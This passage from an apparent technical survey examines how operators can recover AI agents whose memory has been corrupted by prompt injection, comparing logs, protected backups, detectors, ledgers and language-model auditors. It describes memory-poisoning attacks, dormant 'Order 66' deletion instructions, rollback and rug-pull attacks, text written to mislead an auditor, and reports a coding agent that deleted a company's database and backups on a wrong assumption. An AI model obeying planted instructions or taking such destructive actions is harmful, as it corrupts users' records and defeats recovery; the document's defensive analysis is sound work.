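Three months later, Nakajima's follow-up, *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026), tested several of ActiveGraph's claims on 5,540 public logs from an earlier ActiveGraph experiment with simulated players. For every position at which an operator could cut a log and discard the rest, a program checked whether the state could be rebuilt, whether the agent could safely continue, and whether the outside world would look as though the discarded events had never happened.

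| Claim about the cut | Holds | Holds under conditions | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program can rebuild the state | 317,296 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent can continue from there | 160,076 | 120,969 | 36,251 |
| The outside world matches the shortened log | 150,230 | 24,172 | 142,894 |

The program could rebuild the state at every cut, but the agent could not safely continue from 11% of them. All of these cuts fall between a request to the model and its response. In a real ActiveGraph log, event 6 of the example would be at least two entries, one for the request and one for the response. A log cut between them records the request but not the response, so nobody can tell from the log whether the outside service acted on it. An operator can avoid this by moving the cut back to before the request.

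At another 38% of the cuts, the agent can continue only if the program uses the recorded responses instead of repeating the calls. The outside effects in these logs are model calls, which Nakajima counts because they cost money that a rollback cannot recover. The 45% failure rate in the last row therefore doesn't mean that nearly half of all rollbacks would leave a harmful action behind. An agent that sends payments would leave fewer but more serious effects.

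The logs also contain 121 forks that the experiment actually made. The check found no errors in the 16,625 events these forks had copied from their parent runs. But none of the copied events included a model call, so the forks never relied on recorded model responses. Nakajima tested the use of recorded responses separately, with a single fork and a simple program standing in for the model. The fork used the recorded response and made no second call. This is encouraging, but it is one artificial case, and every log in the study comes from ActiveGraph or related software.

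The follow-up also found a second reason the outcome of a partial rerun can be uncertain. If two behaviours react to the same event and write different values to the same fact, the later write replaces the earlier one, so the result depends on which behaviour runs first. A replay of the full log isn't affected, because the log fixes the order. But after an operator removes an event, the later behaviours run again and may add their events in a different order. ActiveGraph normally runs behaviours in a fixed order, which makes the result repeatable but can hide its dependence on that order until a developer changes it.

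### Other agents that keep a log

*The Log is the Agent* and the three system papers below do not test recovery from an attack. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Amazon researchers, describes an agent system in which the log is a complete record of the agent's sessions. Only the program surrounding the model can write to the log. The program computes the model's input by applying a function to the log, and it resumes, rewinds or forks an agent by applying the same function to a different prefix of the log. In the purchasing example, the program would compute a resumed agent's input from all eight events, and the input of an agent rewound to event 3 from the first three.

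To rewind, the program adds a ninth log entry that marks events 4 to 8 as withdrawn, and it leaves those events out when it computes the model's view. They stay in the log, where an investigator can still read them, whereas ChronoMem deletes the later versions. Eisenach and colleagues give a machine-checked proof that the view contains nothing from after the chosen point.

Before one of L3M's file tools changes a file, L3M saves the old contents, and a rewind restores them. Git stores these copies but eventually deletes them, so they could be gone by the time a long-hidden infection is found. A fork also inherits files containing the agent's preferences, its lasting notes and the small programs it has written for itself. If an infected agent has copied the malicious instruction into these files, even a fork from a clean point in the log could bring it back. The operator should check that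 the files, too, date from before the infection.

L3M's main defence is to limit the damage. Eisenach and colleagues assume that a malicious text takes over the model, so they give the model narrow permissions. They tested how much these restrictions reduce performance on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. L3M had a success rate of 27.0% over three attempts when it could use only tools whose effects it could undo or had limited in advance. With a general command line, the rate rose to 41.7%. Claude Code reached 59.5% with the same model and no permission checks. The researchers had not tuned L3M for such tasks, so tuning may close part of the gap to Claude Code. They did not test the rewind function in these experiments.

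In ESAA, a system for programming agents, the agent cannot change the project directly (dos Santos Filho, 2026). It submits a proposal in JSON, a structured text format, to an ordinary program called the orchestrator. The orchestrator checks that the proposal has the right format and that the agent is allowed to make this kind of change. If the proposal passes both checks, the orchestrator records it in the log, applies it and recomputes the state of the project.

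These checks stop malformed and unauthorised proposals, but a false statement in the correct format can pass. A purchasing assistant that is allowed to update supplier records could submit the change from Halden to Brightline as a valid proposal. ESAA also verifies its state by replaying the log and comparing a hash of the result with the stored hash. This reveals edits to the stored state that bypassed the log, but the hashes still match if the infection arrived as a logged event or if an intruder rewrote both the log and the stored state. Tamper-evident logs address the second problem.

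ESAA does not reopen completed tasks. When someone reports a defect, the orchestrator creates a new task to correct it, so the record of the faulty work remains. Dos Santos Filho tried the system on two projects, a web page with 49 events and a clinical dashboard with 86. Agents running four different models worked on the dashboard, which was unfinished, with 31 of 50 tasks complete. The orchestrator rejected no proposals in either project, so the trials did not show whether it would stop a bad one.

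The published extract from the dashboard's log lists only which agent took on or completed each task. Replaying these entries rebuilds the task list but not the contents of the files. An operator who plans to recover an agent's memory from a log should check that the log contains the text of each change.

Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK*, measured how much time event sourcing adds. OpenHands is an open-source toolkit for programming agents that stores each event in its own file. The researchers ran 39,870 events from 433 recorded conversations through the toolkit's storage system. Saving an event took a median of 0.20 milliseconds, while a call to a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds. For the longest conversation, with 358 events, rebuilding the state took 18.9 milliseconds. Full recovery after a crash, which also searches for actions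 with no recorded result, took 32.1 milliseconds. The paper's text gives crash recovery as under 20 milliseconds, which fits only the rebuilding step.

At the same rate, a log of a million events would take about 53 seconds to replay. It could take longer, since the longest conversation in the test was far shorter. Replay time is still unlikely to be the main obstacle to recovery. A selective replay that repeats a hundred model calls one after another would take about two minutes to an hour, and an investigation may take days.

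Crash recovery in OpenHands replays the whole log, so it would restore an infection along with everything else. Its handling of summaries could be more useful, because compaction adds the summary to the log as a new event and keeps the original events. OpenHands replaces the originals with the summary only in the text it sends to the model. If event 6 were such a summary, the notes behind it would still be in the log. An operator could leave out the fraudulent document and the summary, and have the model write a new summary from what remains. Wang and colleagues did not test this use.

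Each OpenHands log covers a single conversation, but the toolkit can also load instructions from text files in the project folder, which persist across conversations. If an infected agent writes a malicious instruction into one of these files, as Cisco's researchers did with Claude Code's memory files, cutting back the log doesn't remove it, so the operator has to restore the file from a separate copy.

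## Backups on a self-hosted agent and who can destroy them

An agent that keeps its memory in ordinary files needs a separate copy of those files for recovery. That copy is often on the same computer and under the same user account as the agent, so an agent that obeys a malicious instruction could delete the copy along with the original.

Many personal and programming agents are self-hosted, meaning their program and memory are on a machine the user controls, although the language model may run elsewhere. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes OpenClaw as running on its owner's machine with full system access and updating its own memory, identity and skill files as it learns.

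*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) examines how well Linux's standard security tools protect an agent's "self-state", meaning its memory and its instruction and configuration files. The researchers assume that an attacker has already deceived the agent through something it read, but that the core of the operating system and the backup software are still trustworthy. They tested only a simplified version of OpenClaw, so the figures may differ for other agents.

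### The same program, file and operation

Suppose the purchasing assistant runs on the company's own server and keeps its notes in a file called MEMORY.md. On day 3 it adds a line with Halden's new toner price. On day 4, after reading the fraudulent document, it adds a line naming Brightline as the approved supplier. Both times, the same program appends a line to the same file under the same user account. The operating system can record both changes accurately, but it has no basis for allowing one and refusing the other.

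Chen and colleagues state the problem formally. Let $\pi(x)$ be what a security tool receives about an operation $x$: the account, the file, the type of operation, and details such as the change in file size. If a malicious operation $a$ and a legitimate operation $\ell$ satisfy

$\pi(a) = \pi(\ell)$,

then any rule that depends only on $\pi$ must treat them alike. A tool that also reads the text has more to go on, but it could still miss a line like the note about re-entering credentials.

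The researchers then tried to block changes to MEMORY.md with five Linux controls. Making the file read-only stopped the agent from overwriting, extending or emptying it, but the agent could still delete the file, move another file into its place or restore its own write permission. Transferring ownership to the administrator account stopped the agent from restoring its write permission. The agent could still delete or replace the file because permission to do so comes from the folder that contains it, and the agent could still write to that folder.

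Three stronger controls, the file system's "immutable" flag and the access-control systems AppArmor and Landlock, blocked all six operations in the test. They also blocked an update that the operator had approved, so an agent under these controls could no longer learn anything. Chen and colleagues suggest sending updates through a separate trusted program or allowing them only at set times, but did not build either. A deceived agent could probably still submit a false supplier through the approved route.

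Blocking all changes by the agent suits a backup much better than live memory, because the agent never has a legitimate reason to change a backup. A common mistake is to keep a read-only backup in a folder that the agent can write to, because the agent can still delete it.

### Testing who can destroy the backup

The recovery experiment varied who owned the backup and what the attack did. The backup belonged either to a separate, protected account or to the same user as the agent. The attack either corrupted only the agent's files or also tried to destroy the backup. In each case, the researchers took a snapshot at the end of a session, made one legitimate update, ran the attack and then tried to restore the snapshot.

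| Owner of the backup | Corruption only | Corruption and destruction of backups |
|---|---|---|
| Protected account | Restored | Restored |
| Same user as the agent | Restored | Backup lost, restore failed |

In the three successful cases, the restored files matched the snapshot byte for byte and passed a separate check that they worked. In a supplementary test with the protected store, the researchers restored the files after all eight attacks, which covered different kinds of files and operations.

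The one failure is unsurprising, because a program can normally delete files that its own account controls. The experiment is more useful as a warning about how people test backups. An operator who damages a memory file and then restores it successfully has tested only the left-hand column, where both arrangements succeed.

Separating the accounts is fairly simple. The backup program has its own account with permission to read the agent's files, and the agent has no permission on the backup store. The separation fails if the agent can act as administrator, which an agent with full system access may be able to do. A hardware-protected ledger, such as the one in ElephantAgent, can also keep records out of an agent's reach.

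The agent may also be able to remove a clean copy without accessing the backup store. If the backup program saves a version after every change and keeps the last ten, ten trivial changes to MEMORY.md would make it delete every earlier version. Keeping some copies for a fixed time, regardless of how many newer ones exist, prevents this.

An accident in April 2026 showed the risk of shared authority over backups. PocketOS, a small maker of car rental software, was using the programming agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent deleted the company's production database and its backups on 24 April with a single call to Railway, the cloud provider. Jacobs explains in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data.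 The agent was trying to fix a credential problem and wrongly assumed that the deletion would affect only a test environment.

The newest remaining backup was three months old. At the time of Jacobs's report, PocketOS was reconstructing bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Nobody attacked the company, and the lost data was a business database rather than agent memory. But an infected agent with the same access token could have made the same call on purpose.

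In the KAUST experiment, the researchers also knew which snapshot was clean, because they had made it just before the attack. An operator who discovers an infection on day 10 doesn't know which snapshots are clean. Chen and colleagues leave unresolved how to choose a restore point, how to estimate when the corruption began, and how to restore several files to a consistent state.

### Alarms that trigger a rollback

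If a detector caught an infection as it happened, the operator could simply restore the snapshot from before that session. The company might automate this and restore the previous snapshot after every alarm. Whether that is sensible depends on how often the detector flags ordinary learning as an attack.

Chen and colleagues tested nine detectors on 55 attacks and 60 normal runs. In 35 of the attacks, the model itself wrote the malicious content after the researchers exposed it to a poisoned message, file or tool result. The researchers carried out the other 20 directly under the agent's account. The normal runs covered programming, research questions, system operations and general office tasks. The table shows seven of the detectors.

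| Detector | What raises an alarm | Attacks it could assess | Attacks caught | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Any change to a self-state file | 55 | 52 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | A file operation that matches a rule | 55 | 43 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | An unfamiliar sequence of requests to the operating system | 55 | 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | An unusual pattern of links between programs and files | 41 | 35 | 35 of 47 |
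| Statistical model for each type of work | A write of unusual size or timing | 23 | 20 | 7 of 60 |
| CART, a decision tree | Learned patterns in size, timing and file type | 23 | 15 | 3 of 60 |
| FIGS, a sum of small decision trees | The same | 23 | 13 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE flagged all 32 normal runs in which the agent had changed its self-state and none of the 28 in which it had not, so in effect it detects change. If every AIDE alarm triggered a rollback, the system would undo each legitimate update at the end of the session that made it, and the agent would learn nothing, just as if its memory were immutable.

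CART and FIGS are the most selective detectors in the table, but they work only on writes whose size the monitoring system can measure, which excludes 32 of the 55 attacks. If those count as missed, CART caught 27% of all attacks and FIGS caught 24%.

Suppose the purchasing assistant updates its memory in 1,000 sessions a year, and an attacker infects it in one of them. At the rates in the study, AIDE would raise an alarm in practically every session. CART and FIGS each flagged 3 of the 32 normal runs that changed self-state, so either one would raise about 94 false alarms. Either would have roughly a one-in-four chance of catching the attack. Rolling back automatically whenever CART or FIGS raised an alarm would destroy the updates from about 94 good sessions and probably leave the infection in place.

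These estimates are rough because the 60 normal runs came from only 20 tasks, each repeated three times. The 95% confidence interval for CART's and FIGS's false-alarm rate runs from 0% to 13%. The four types of work are not a representative sample of how people use agents. But AIDE's result follows directly from what it measures, so a larger sample would hardly change it.

An attacker could also abuse automatic rollback. Someone who knows what triggers an alarm could repeatedly send the agent harmless text that sets it off, erasing the agent's legitimate updates without planting anything.

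A safer response to an alarm would be to save an extra snapshot and have a person review the change. At five minutes per review, 94 false alarms would take about eight hours a year, and 1,000 would take about 83. The company could also keep AIDE's alarms as a record of which sessions changed the memory, so that an investigator on day 10 could start with those sessions. The record might be incomplete, because AIDE missed three attacks.

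The operating system can often also help trace a change to its source. Chen and colleagues compared 21 runs in which a malicious write succeeded with 21 clean runs of the same tasks. The monitoring system identified the changed file and the responsible program in all 42. Where the malicious text had arrived in a file, the system linked that file to the later write in 12 of 13 cases. In the other eight, the text came through a message or the network, so there was no file to find. The clean runs gave almost the same result, with links in 13 of 13 cases, so an investigator can use a link to find the document behind a change but not to tell whether that document was malicious.

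### How much a rollback loses

How much a rollback loses also depends on how much the agent's state normally changes. Chen and colleagues counted the self-state objects modified in each of 236 normal sessions. An object is roughly one file, or a group of files with the same purpose. The median session changed one object, 86 sessions changed none, and no session changed more than three.

| Type of work | Sessions | Mean number of objects changed | Most in any session |
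|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 60 | 0.15 | 1 |
| General assistance | 50 | 0.74 | 3 |
| Research questions | 60 | 0.83 | 1 |
| System operations | 66 | 2.09 | 3 |

An agent that manages its own settings therefore loses far more in a typical rollback than one that mostly edits code.

Multiplying these averages by the number of sessions since the restore point can overstate how many objects a rollback affects, because the study counts each object once, however often the agent changes it. If the purchasing assistant updates one object in each of seven daily sessions, rolling back all seven affects seven objects if they are all different, but only one if the assistant updates the same price list every day. The averages don't show which case applies, and the researchers did not measure how the number of distinct objects grows over longer periods.

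The count is also a poor guide to the value of what the agent loses. A file with seven days of new prices counts as one object, and so does a file whose only change is a corrected spelling. An operator has to look at the changes to know what a restore would erase, for example by comparing the current file with the snapshot before restoring.

### Agent Memory Guard

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, offers an open-source tool called Agent Memory Guard that combines several of these protections. The tool checks every read and write between an agent and its memory store. A policy file determines whether it allows a suspicious entry, removes the sensitive part, quarantines the entry or blocks it. The tool also logs each decision and can take snapshots of the memory and restore them.

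The tool stores a hash of the content of each entry that should never change. If a program alters one of these entries without going through the guard, the content no longer matches the hash. The purchasing company could protect Halden's payment account this way and update it only by hand. This avoids the problem in the KAUST study for a few important facts, because any change to them is suspicious. It doesn't work for prices, which the assistant has to update itself.

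Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports that the detectors caught 37 of 40 attack samples in the project's own benchmark and flagged none of the 15 harmless ones. Two of the three misses were access tokens slightly longer than the detector was designed to catch, and the third was a large block of data just under the size limit.

With only 15 harmless samples, that result is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate as high as 18%. The samples also tested for recognisable signs of attack, such as phrases typical of injected commands, leaked secrets and oversized entries. A plain sentence naming Brightline as an approved supplier contains none of these signs. The detection rules are public, and as of June 2026 the project had not tested the guard against attackers who write their text to avoid them.

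The snapshots need the same separation as any other backup. In OWASP's example code, the guard runs inside the agent's own program, and the project's package page doesn't specify which account owns the snapshot store. If the agent's account owns it, an infected agent with command-line access could delete the snapshots. The example also labels a snapshot "known-good", but the developer types in that label and the guard doesn't verify it.

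### An offline copy and records of known origin

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a more destructive attack, the "Order 66" scenario, named after the Star Wars command that turns a trusted army against the people it protects. Many agents carry the same dormant instruction, perhaps in a shared memory, and a later message tells them to delete everything they can reach, including backups. Matsuoka reports no experiments, and he found no attack in the public record up to 5 August 2026 that had gone through all the stages.

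He considers protected recovery one of the few defences that work regardless of how the instruction reached the agents. It cannot prevent the first deletions, but it can keep them from becoming a permanent loss across the whole organisation. He recommends keeping at least one recovery copy offline or under separate administration, placing the backup accounts out of the agents' reach, and preventing agents from making many backups expire at once.

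An offline copy, such as a disk that someone disconnects after each backup, protects against more than a separate account does, because it survives even if an attacker gains control of the server. However, if the purchasing company connects the disk once a week, it could lose up to a week of updates.

Neither kind of protection ensures that a backup is clean. If the company backs up to the disk on day 7, the backup will include the Brightline note from day 4. Matsuoka therefore advises against restoring a memory database without checking its contents first. He would first revoke the agents' credentials and stop them synchronising with one another, then rebuild the memory from records whose origin is known. Before reconnecting the agents, the operator should check that neither a backup nor another agent has brought back the dormant instruction.

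The rebuild has to cover more than the agent's memory, because malware can also change its settings. In May 2026, malware called Mini Shai-Hulud spread through about 323 packages in npm, a public library of JavaScript code. It changed Claude Code's settings file so that every session started by running a command that collected login credentials.

For the purchasing assistant, rebuilding would mean reading Halden's price list again, re-entering the buyers' instructions from their original messages, and leaving out the fraudulent document and everything the assistant derived from it. PocketOS similarly had to reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. Like selective replay, this method can recover legitimate facts from after the infection, but it takes longer than a rollback and cannot recover facts whose source nobody kept. If a buyer corrected a delivery address in a conversation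 the company did not save, the only remaining copy may be in the infected memory, and someone has to ask the buyer again.

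## ElephantAgent, which has an auditor find the last clean state

A protected backup survives an attack, but the operator still has to find out which copy is clean. *ElephantAgent* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assigns that task to an auditor, which can be a language model. The auditor reads the agent's history and identifies the first step at which malicious content entered. The system then restores the latest snapshot from before that step.

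ElephantAgent guarantees "contextual state continuity", which means the agent acts only on the latest authorised version of its memory and tool descriptions. It also guarantees "historical traceability", which means an operator can examine past states and return to a good one if the records and snapshots still exist.

Continuity protects against changes from outside the agent's normal operation, such as an intruder editing a memory file on the server. But the purchasing assistant wrote the Brightline note itself, so ElephantAgent would record the change as authorised and accept the infected memory at every later check. The company would need traceability to undo the change.

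### From check to commit

ElephantAgent protects a state $C_t = \langle T_t, M_t \rangle$, where $T_t$ contains the agent's tool descriptions and $M_t$ contains its standing instructions, its own notes, and the transcript of requests, tool results and replies. After each request, the system computes a hash, $h_t = H(C_t)$, and adds the pair $(t, h_t)$ to an append-only ledger on other machines. The ledger accepts an entry only if its $t$ is one higher than the previous entry's. The ledger contains no text, so the system keeps encrypted snapshots of the state on the agent's side.

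A program called the Context Guard runs alongside the agent and handles each request as follows:

1. It reads the current tool descriptions and memory and computes their hash.
2. It asks the ledger for the latest entry and sends a fresh random number with the question. The ledger signs a reply that includes this number, so an attacker cannot pass off an old reply as a new one.
3. It compares the ledger's entry number and hash with its own. If either differs, it stops the request before the agent uses the memory.
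4. After the agent has planned and carried out the request, the Context Guard computes the next state without writing it to disk.
5. It sends the hash of the next state to the ledger and waits for a signed receipt.
6. It writes the new memory to disk and adds the receipt to a local record of the history. If a snapshot is due, it saves one.

A crash between steps 5 and 6 would leave the ledger one entry ahead of the disk, which looks just like an attack. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes the same problem in older designs, where a badly timed crash could make a program wrongly flag an honest server. The Context Guard avoids this by saving a sealed record of the planned change before step 5. After a crash, it compares this record with the ledger and finishes writing if the ledger has the new hash. Otherwise,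 it discards the plan. A crash before the commit can still cause the agent to repeat an outside action when the user resends the request.

Users sometimes edit an agent's instruction file themselves. The Context Guard cannot tell such an edit from tampering, so the user has to approve the exact text before and after the change. The edit enters the ledger with the next request.

### Old memory as an attack

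An attacker can steer an agent by restoring an outdated file. Jin and colleagues give the example of AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions, which once authorised an outside reviewer until the user revoked the authorisation. If an attacker puts the earlier version back, the agent treats the reviewer as authorised again, although the file contains no forged text.

The purchasing assistant has the same weakness. Suppose the company drops a supplier on day 6 after a dispute. Someone with access to the server could then restore the memory from day 5, and the assistant would resume ordering from that supplier. A person who inspected the restored file for malicious instructions would find none.

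Signatures don't prevent this, because they prove only who wrote a text and that nobody has altered it, and the memory of day 5 still has a valid signature. If the system keeps its signatures and log next to the memory, the attacker can restore all of them, and they will still match. *Rollbaccine* (2025), a study of the same attack on disks, adds that a program restarting on a restored disk cannot distinguish the attack from an ordinary crash. To detect the attack, the program needs a record of the latest version that the attacker cannot also roll back. ElephantAgent uses its remote ledger for this. In *Opal* (2026), a design for private personal memory, the user's client program instead sends the current count with every request.

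Jin and colleagues tested two attacks using DeepSeek Harness, an open-source program for running agents. One attack restored old memory. In the other, known as a rug pull, a tool provider changed the tool's description after the user had approved it. The unprotected system leaked data in 10 of 10 trials, and the system with ElephantAgent leaked in none. ElephantAgent rejected every attempt before the agent began to plan. Comparing hashes gives the same answer every time, so these trials mainly confirm that the software works as designed.

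None of the existing defences in the comparison stopped both attacks. One of them, a third-party implementation of *MemLineage* (2026), signs every memory entry and records its hash in an append-only log, but the signatures and the log roll back with the memory. "Pins", which are stored records of a tool's approved description, also roll back. An operator could probably close this gap in MemLineage by regularly copying the log's latest hash to another machine.

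The paper also lists which check catches each kind of attack:

| What the attacker does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Changes a tool's description after approval | The hash no longer matches the ledger |
| Edits a memory file | The hash no longer matches, or the sealed file fails to open |
| Restores an older memory | The hash matches an earlier entry instead of the latest one |
| Replays an old reply from the ledger | The Context Guard rejects it |
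| Sets up a false ledger server | The server cannot prove that it runs the expected software |
| Plants text in a document the agent reads | The ledger accepts the resulting change |

The last row describes how most of the infections in the earlier experiments began. Signed memory has the same limitation. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) argues that MemLineage cannot detect a malicious rule that the agent stores through its own authorised route. MemLineage also refuses sensitive actions that rely on memory derived from untrusted outside material, and this safeguard might stop an order to Brightline. But the assistant also learns Halden's prices from outside documents, so the company would have to configure this safeguard carefully to avoid blocking legitimate orders.

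### Letting the operator go back

A system that rejects every old state would also reject the operator's own rollback. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, point out that earlier protections treated all rollbacks as attacks. Their system, Rebound, distinguishes authorised rollbacks by recording each one as a new event. If the current version is 9 and an administrator restores the content of version 3, Rebound creates version 10 with that content and a note of its source. The version number keeps rising, and the log shows who ordered the rollback and why. An attacker using a compromised administrator account could still order a harmful rollback but could not hide it.

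Rebound also protects the choice of restore point. An attacker who controls the storage could show an administrator an outdated list of snapshots, leading them to pick a version that the company has since withdrawn. Rebound checks the list against the latest sealed record. It marks a withdrawn version with a permanent entry, called a tombstone, that prevents anyone from restoring it. Once the purchasing company knows that the snapshots of days 4 to 9 are infected, it could block them with tombstones. Burke and colleagues tested Rebound on software releases rather than agent memory, and it added less than a second to simple builds.

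ElephantAgent handles a rollback by starting a new ledger. Suppose the auditor names step $k$ as the first bad one. The restore point is then

$j = \max\{\, i < k : \text{snapshot } i \text{ exists and passes the checks} \,\}$.

The checks require a valid receipt from the ledger for step $i$ and a snapshot whose hash matches that receipt. The Context Guard restores the snapshot and closes the old ledger with an entry whose hash no real memory can have. It then opens a new ledger with the restored state as entry 0, while the old entries remain as evidence. If an attacker later puts back a saved copy of the infected memory, the Context Guard compares it with the closing entry and rejects it.

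The system adds a ledger entry for every request but may take snapshots less often. If it takes one after every tenth request and the fraudulent document arrived in request 47, the company has to restore the snapshot from request 40. It loses the clean updates from requests 41 to 46 as well as everything after the infection. Nobody can rebuild the missing states from the hashes in the ledger, because a hash does not contain the original text. Users have to enter the lost updates again.

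An intruder with control of the server cannot forge snapshots but can delete them. If the intruder deletes the snapshots of days 1 to 3, the latest clean restore point for a day 4 infection is day 0. If the entire sealed history disappears, the current session stops, and the user must approve whatever memory is on the machine before starting again. If that memory is infected, approving it makes it the trusted starting state of a new ledger. The company therefore still needs a separate backup like the one Chen and colleagues tested.

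### The recovery experiment

Jin and colleagues tested recovery from an infection that the ledger had accepted. They gave an agent five steps of work and placed a malicious notice in the third. The notice changed the agent's state, and the system committed the change as it would any other. The Context Guard then verified the recorded history and released it to the auditor, which was GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model.

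In all 10 trials, the auditor identified the third step, and the system restored the snapshot from the second step. The recovery command took a median of 1.80 seconds. The auditor also checked 10 clean histories and flagged none.

This is direct evidence that a language model can find an infection in a recorded history and that the rest of the recovery works. But ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26% on histories like these. The histories were also much shorter than real ones. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that an agent's record of a single task may run to dozens or hundreds of steps, and that models can be unreliable when judging long records.

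Length matters partly because a longer history gives the auditor more chances to flag a harmless step. Suppose it wrongly flags each clean step with a 1% chance, independently. The ten infected histories contain 20 clean steps before the notice, and if the clean histories also had five steps each, they add another 50. The auditor would flag none of these 70 steps about half the time, since $0.99^{70} \approx 0.49$. But in a history with 200 clean steps before the infection, it would flag at least one of them about 87% of the time. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a nearly perfect auditor from one that would usually pick the wrong step in a long history.

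Research on ordinary agent failures suggests that the auditor's task can be hard. *FALAT* (2026) describes a method for finding the decisive error in a failed run, the one whose correction would have made the run succeed. The method identified the right step in 46.0% of algorithm-generated records and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones, better than the earlier method it was compared with. These figures come from models older than GPT-6 Astra, and the errors were ordinary mistakes rather than attacks. A planted command may be easier to spot than a subtle reasoning mistake, but an attacker has a reason to hide it.

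Whether the auditor errs early or late also matters. Suppose the fraudulent document arrived at step 47 and the system has a snapshot of every step. If the auditor names step 30, the company loses 17 clean steps but gets a clean memory. If the auditor names step 60, the system restores step 59, which is infected. That snapshot passes every check because it is an authentic past state, and the Context Guard makes it the starting point of the new ledger. An operator who doubts the auditor's answer may therefore prefer a somewhat earlier restore point.

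### Instructions that wait or change their wording

The notice in the experiment was visible in the history, but an infection may look harmless when it enters. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) describes a delayed attack over four sessions. In the first, the agent reads a document of supposed compliance rules and saves them to memory. The next two sessions are ordinary. The agent acts on the malicious rule only in the fourth session, when the original conversation is gone.

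An auditor examining the history after the second session sees only an agent saving a company rule at a user's request, and would need outside knowledge to recognise the rule as false. The task is easier after the fourth session, because the auditor can start from the harmful action and work backwards.

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) works through such a case. An attacker disguises a command that deletes the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule, and the agent saves it as a user preference. The audit traces the deletion to the stored preference, and the preference to the outside text that caused the agent to save it. In the purchasing case, an investigator could similarly start from the employee's report of orders to Brightline. If the document named Brightline, the investigator could search successive snapshots for the first one that contains the name.

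This search fails if the assistant has reworded the instruction. Suppose the day 4 document says only that toner should come from whichever supplier offers same-day dispatch, and on day 6 the assistant writes a note concluding that this means Brightline. A search for the name leads to day 6, so the company restores day 5. The restored memory still contains the rule about dispatch, and the assistant may soon reach the same conclusion again. The auditor has to find out both when the name first appeared and why the assistant wrote the day 6 note.

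*MemAudit* (2026) looks for such causes by starting from observed harmful behaviour and ranking the stored memories by suspicion. The ranking considers how the agent's behaviour would change without a given memory and whether that memory relates to the rest of the store in unusual ways. MemAudit then removes the suspicious entries, which substantially reduced the success of attacks in its experiments. An operator could instead use the ranking to find the source of an infection and then restore the whole memory from before it appeared. This combination might find the dispatch rule in the example, but the removal experiments do not test it.

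### An auditor that reads the attacker's text

The auditor has to read the malicious document to find it, so the attacker can use the document to mislead the auditor. For example, the attacker might write in the fraudulent document that the compliance team has already reviewed it and that the trouble began with a later email. The Context Guard's checks don't protect against this, because they ensure that the auditor receives the history exactly as the system recorded it, including the attacker's false claims.

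Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, found that text planted in security logs could lead a small older model, acting as an analyst, to classify attacks as harmless. Newer models resist better but not perfectly. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that malicious instructions in outside content succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, in 3.77% of attempts on average. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than Sol, without giving a rate. These tests measure whether a model carries out an attacker's instruction, but an auditor could follow none and still believe a false statement about when the infection began.

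Jin and colleagues' proof of recovery depends on their assumption that the auditor is trustworthy. The proof shows that the restored memory is an authentic earlier state, but the auditor has to decide whether that state is clean. At worst, a misled auditor picks the wrong snapshot. It cannot insert text into the memory, because the Context Guard accepts only a step number from the auditor and checks the snapshot again before restoring it.

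A company can reduce this risk by having a person review the auditor's answer. Reading one suspicious step and comparing the states before and after it takes far less time than reading the whole history. The reviewer should also read the restored memory, because if the auditor names too late a step, its answer directs attention away from the true source. If an infection looks like company policy, the reviewer needs to ask whoever is responsible for that policy whether it is real.

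The audit may also have to cover more than the protected state. ElephantAgent doesn't protect working files, such as test logs and build outputs, because other programs constantly change them. If the fraudulent document is still in the purchasing assistant's working folder after the restore, the assistant can read it again and write the same note into the clean memory. The operator has to remove or quarantine the document before restarting the assistant.

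Jin and colleagues recommend periodic audits. A weekly audit that recognised the infection would limit the loss to about a week, plus any gap between snapshots. But a regular audit usually starts without a report of harm, so it is least suited to finding dormant instructions.

### Running time and trusted hardware

Jin and colleagues timed an agent with and without ElephantAgent on five programming tasks, from adding a function to a small program to extending a query engine of about 840 lines. With ElephantAgent, the agent completed all five and took 2 to 7 percent longer, after the researchers removed random variation in the model's response time. An earlier version of the paper timed the separate steps on three office and programming tasks. Checking the state took about 4.3 milliseconds per request, and committing and saving the new state took about 5.3. Starting the system took 1.8 seconds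 instead of 0.2, mainly because the machines first had to verify one another's software.

The hardware is a bigger obstacle for many users. The agent program, the Context Guard and the ledger all run in trusted execution environments, protected areas where the processor shields a program's memory even from the machine's operator. The prototype used Intel's version, TDX, on rented cloud servers. Burke and colleagues note that TDX and its AMD counterpart lack a built-in counter that only goes up, so a system needs a separate device or service to track the latest version. ElephantAgent's ledger does this by running as several copies.

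The agent stops if the Context Guard cannot reach a majority of these copies. The earlier prototype had five copies, three of them on one machine, whose failure would have stopped every protected agent until someone repaired the ledger. A company would spread the copies more widely. It would also need a secure way to distribute the secret keys, which the researchers loaded from local storage for their experiments.

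A small company that trusts its server but not its agent could get part of the protection more cheaply by keeping the latest version number and hash under a separate account on another machine. A program would check the memory against them before each session. This would reveal if the agent, or someone using its account, had put back an old memory. It would not stop an intruder with full control of the server, who could disable the check.

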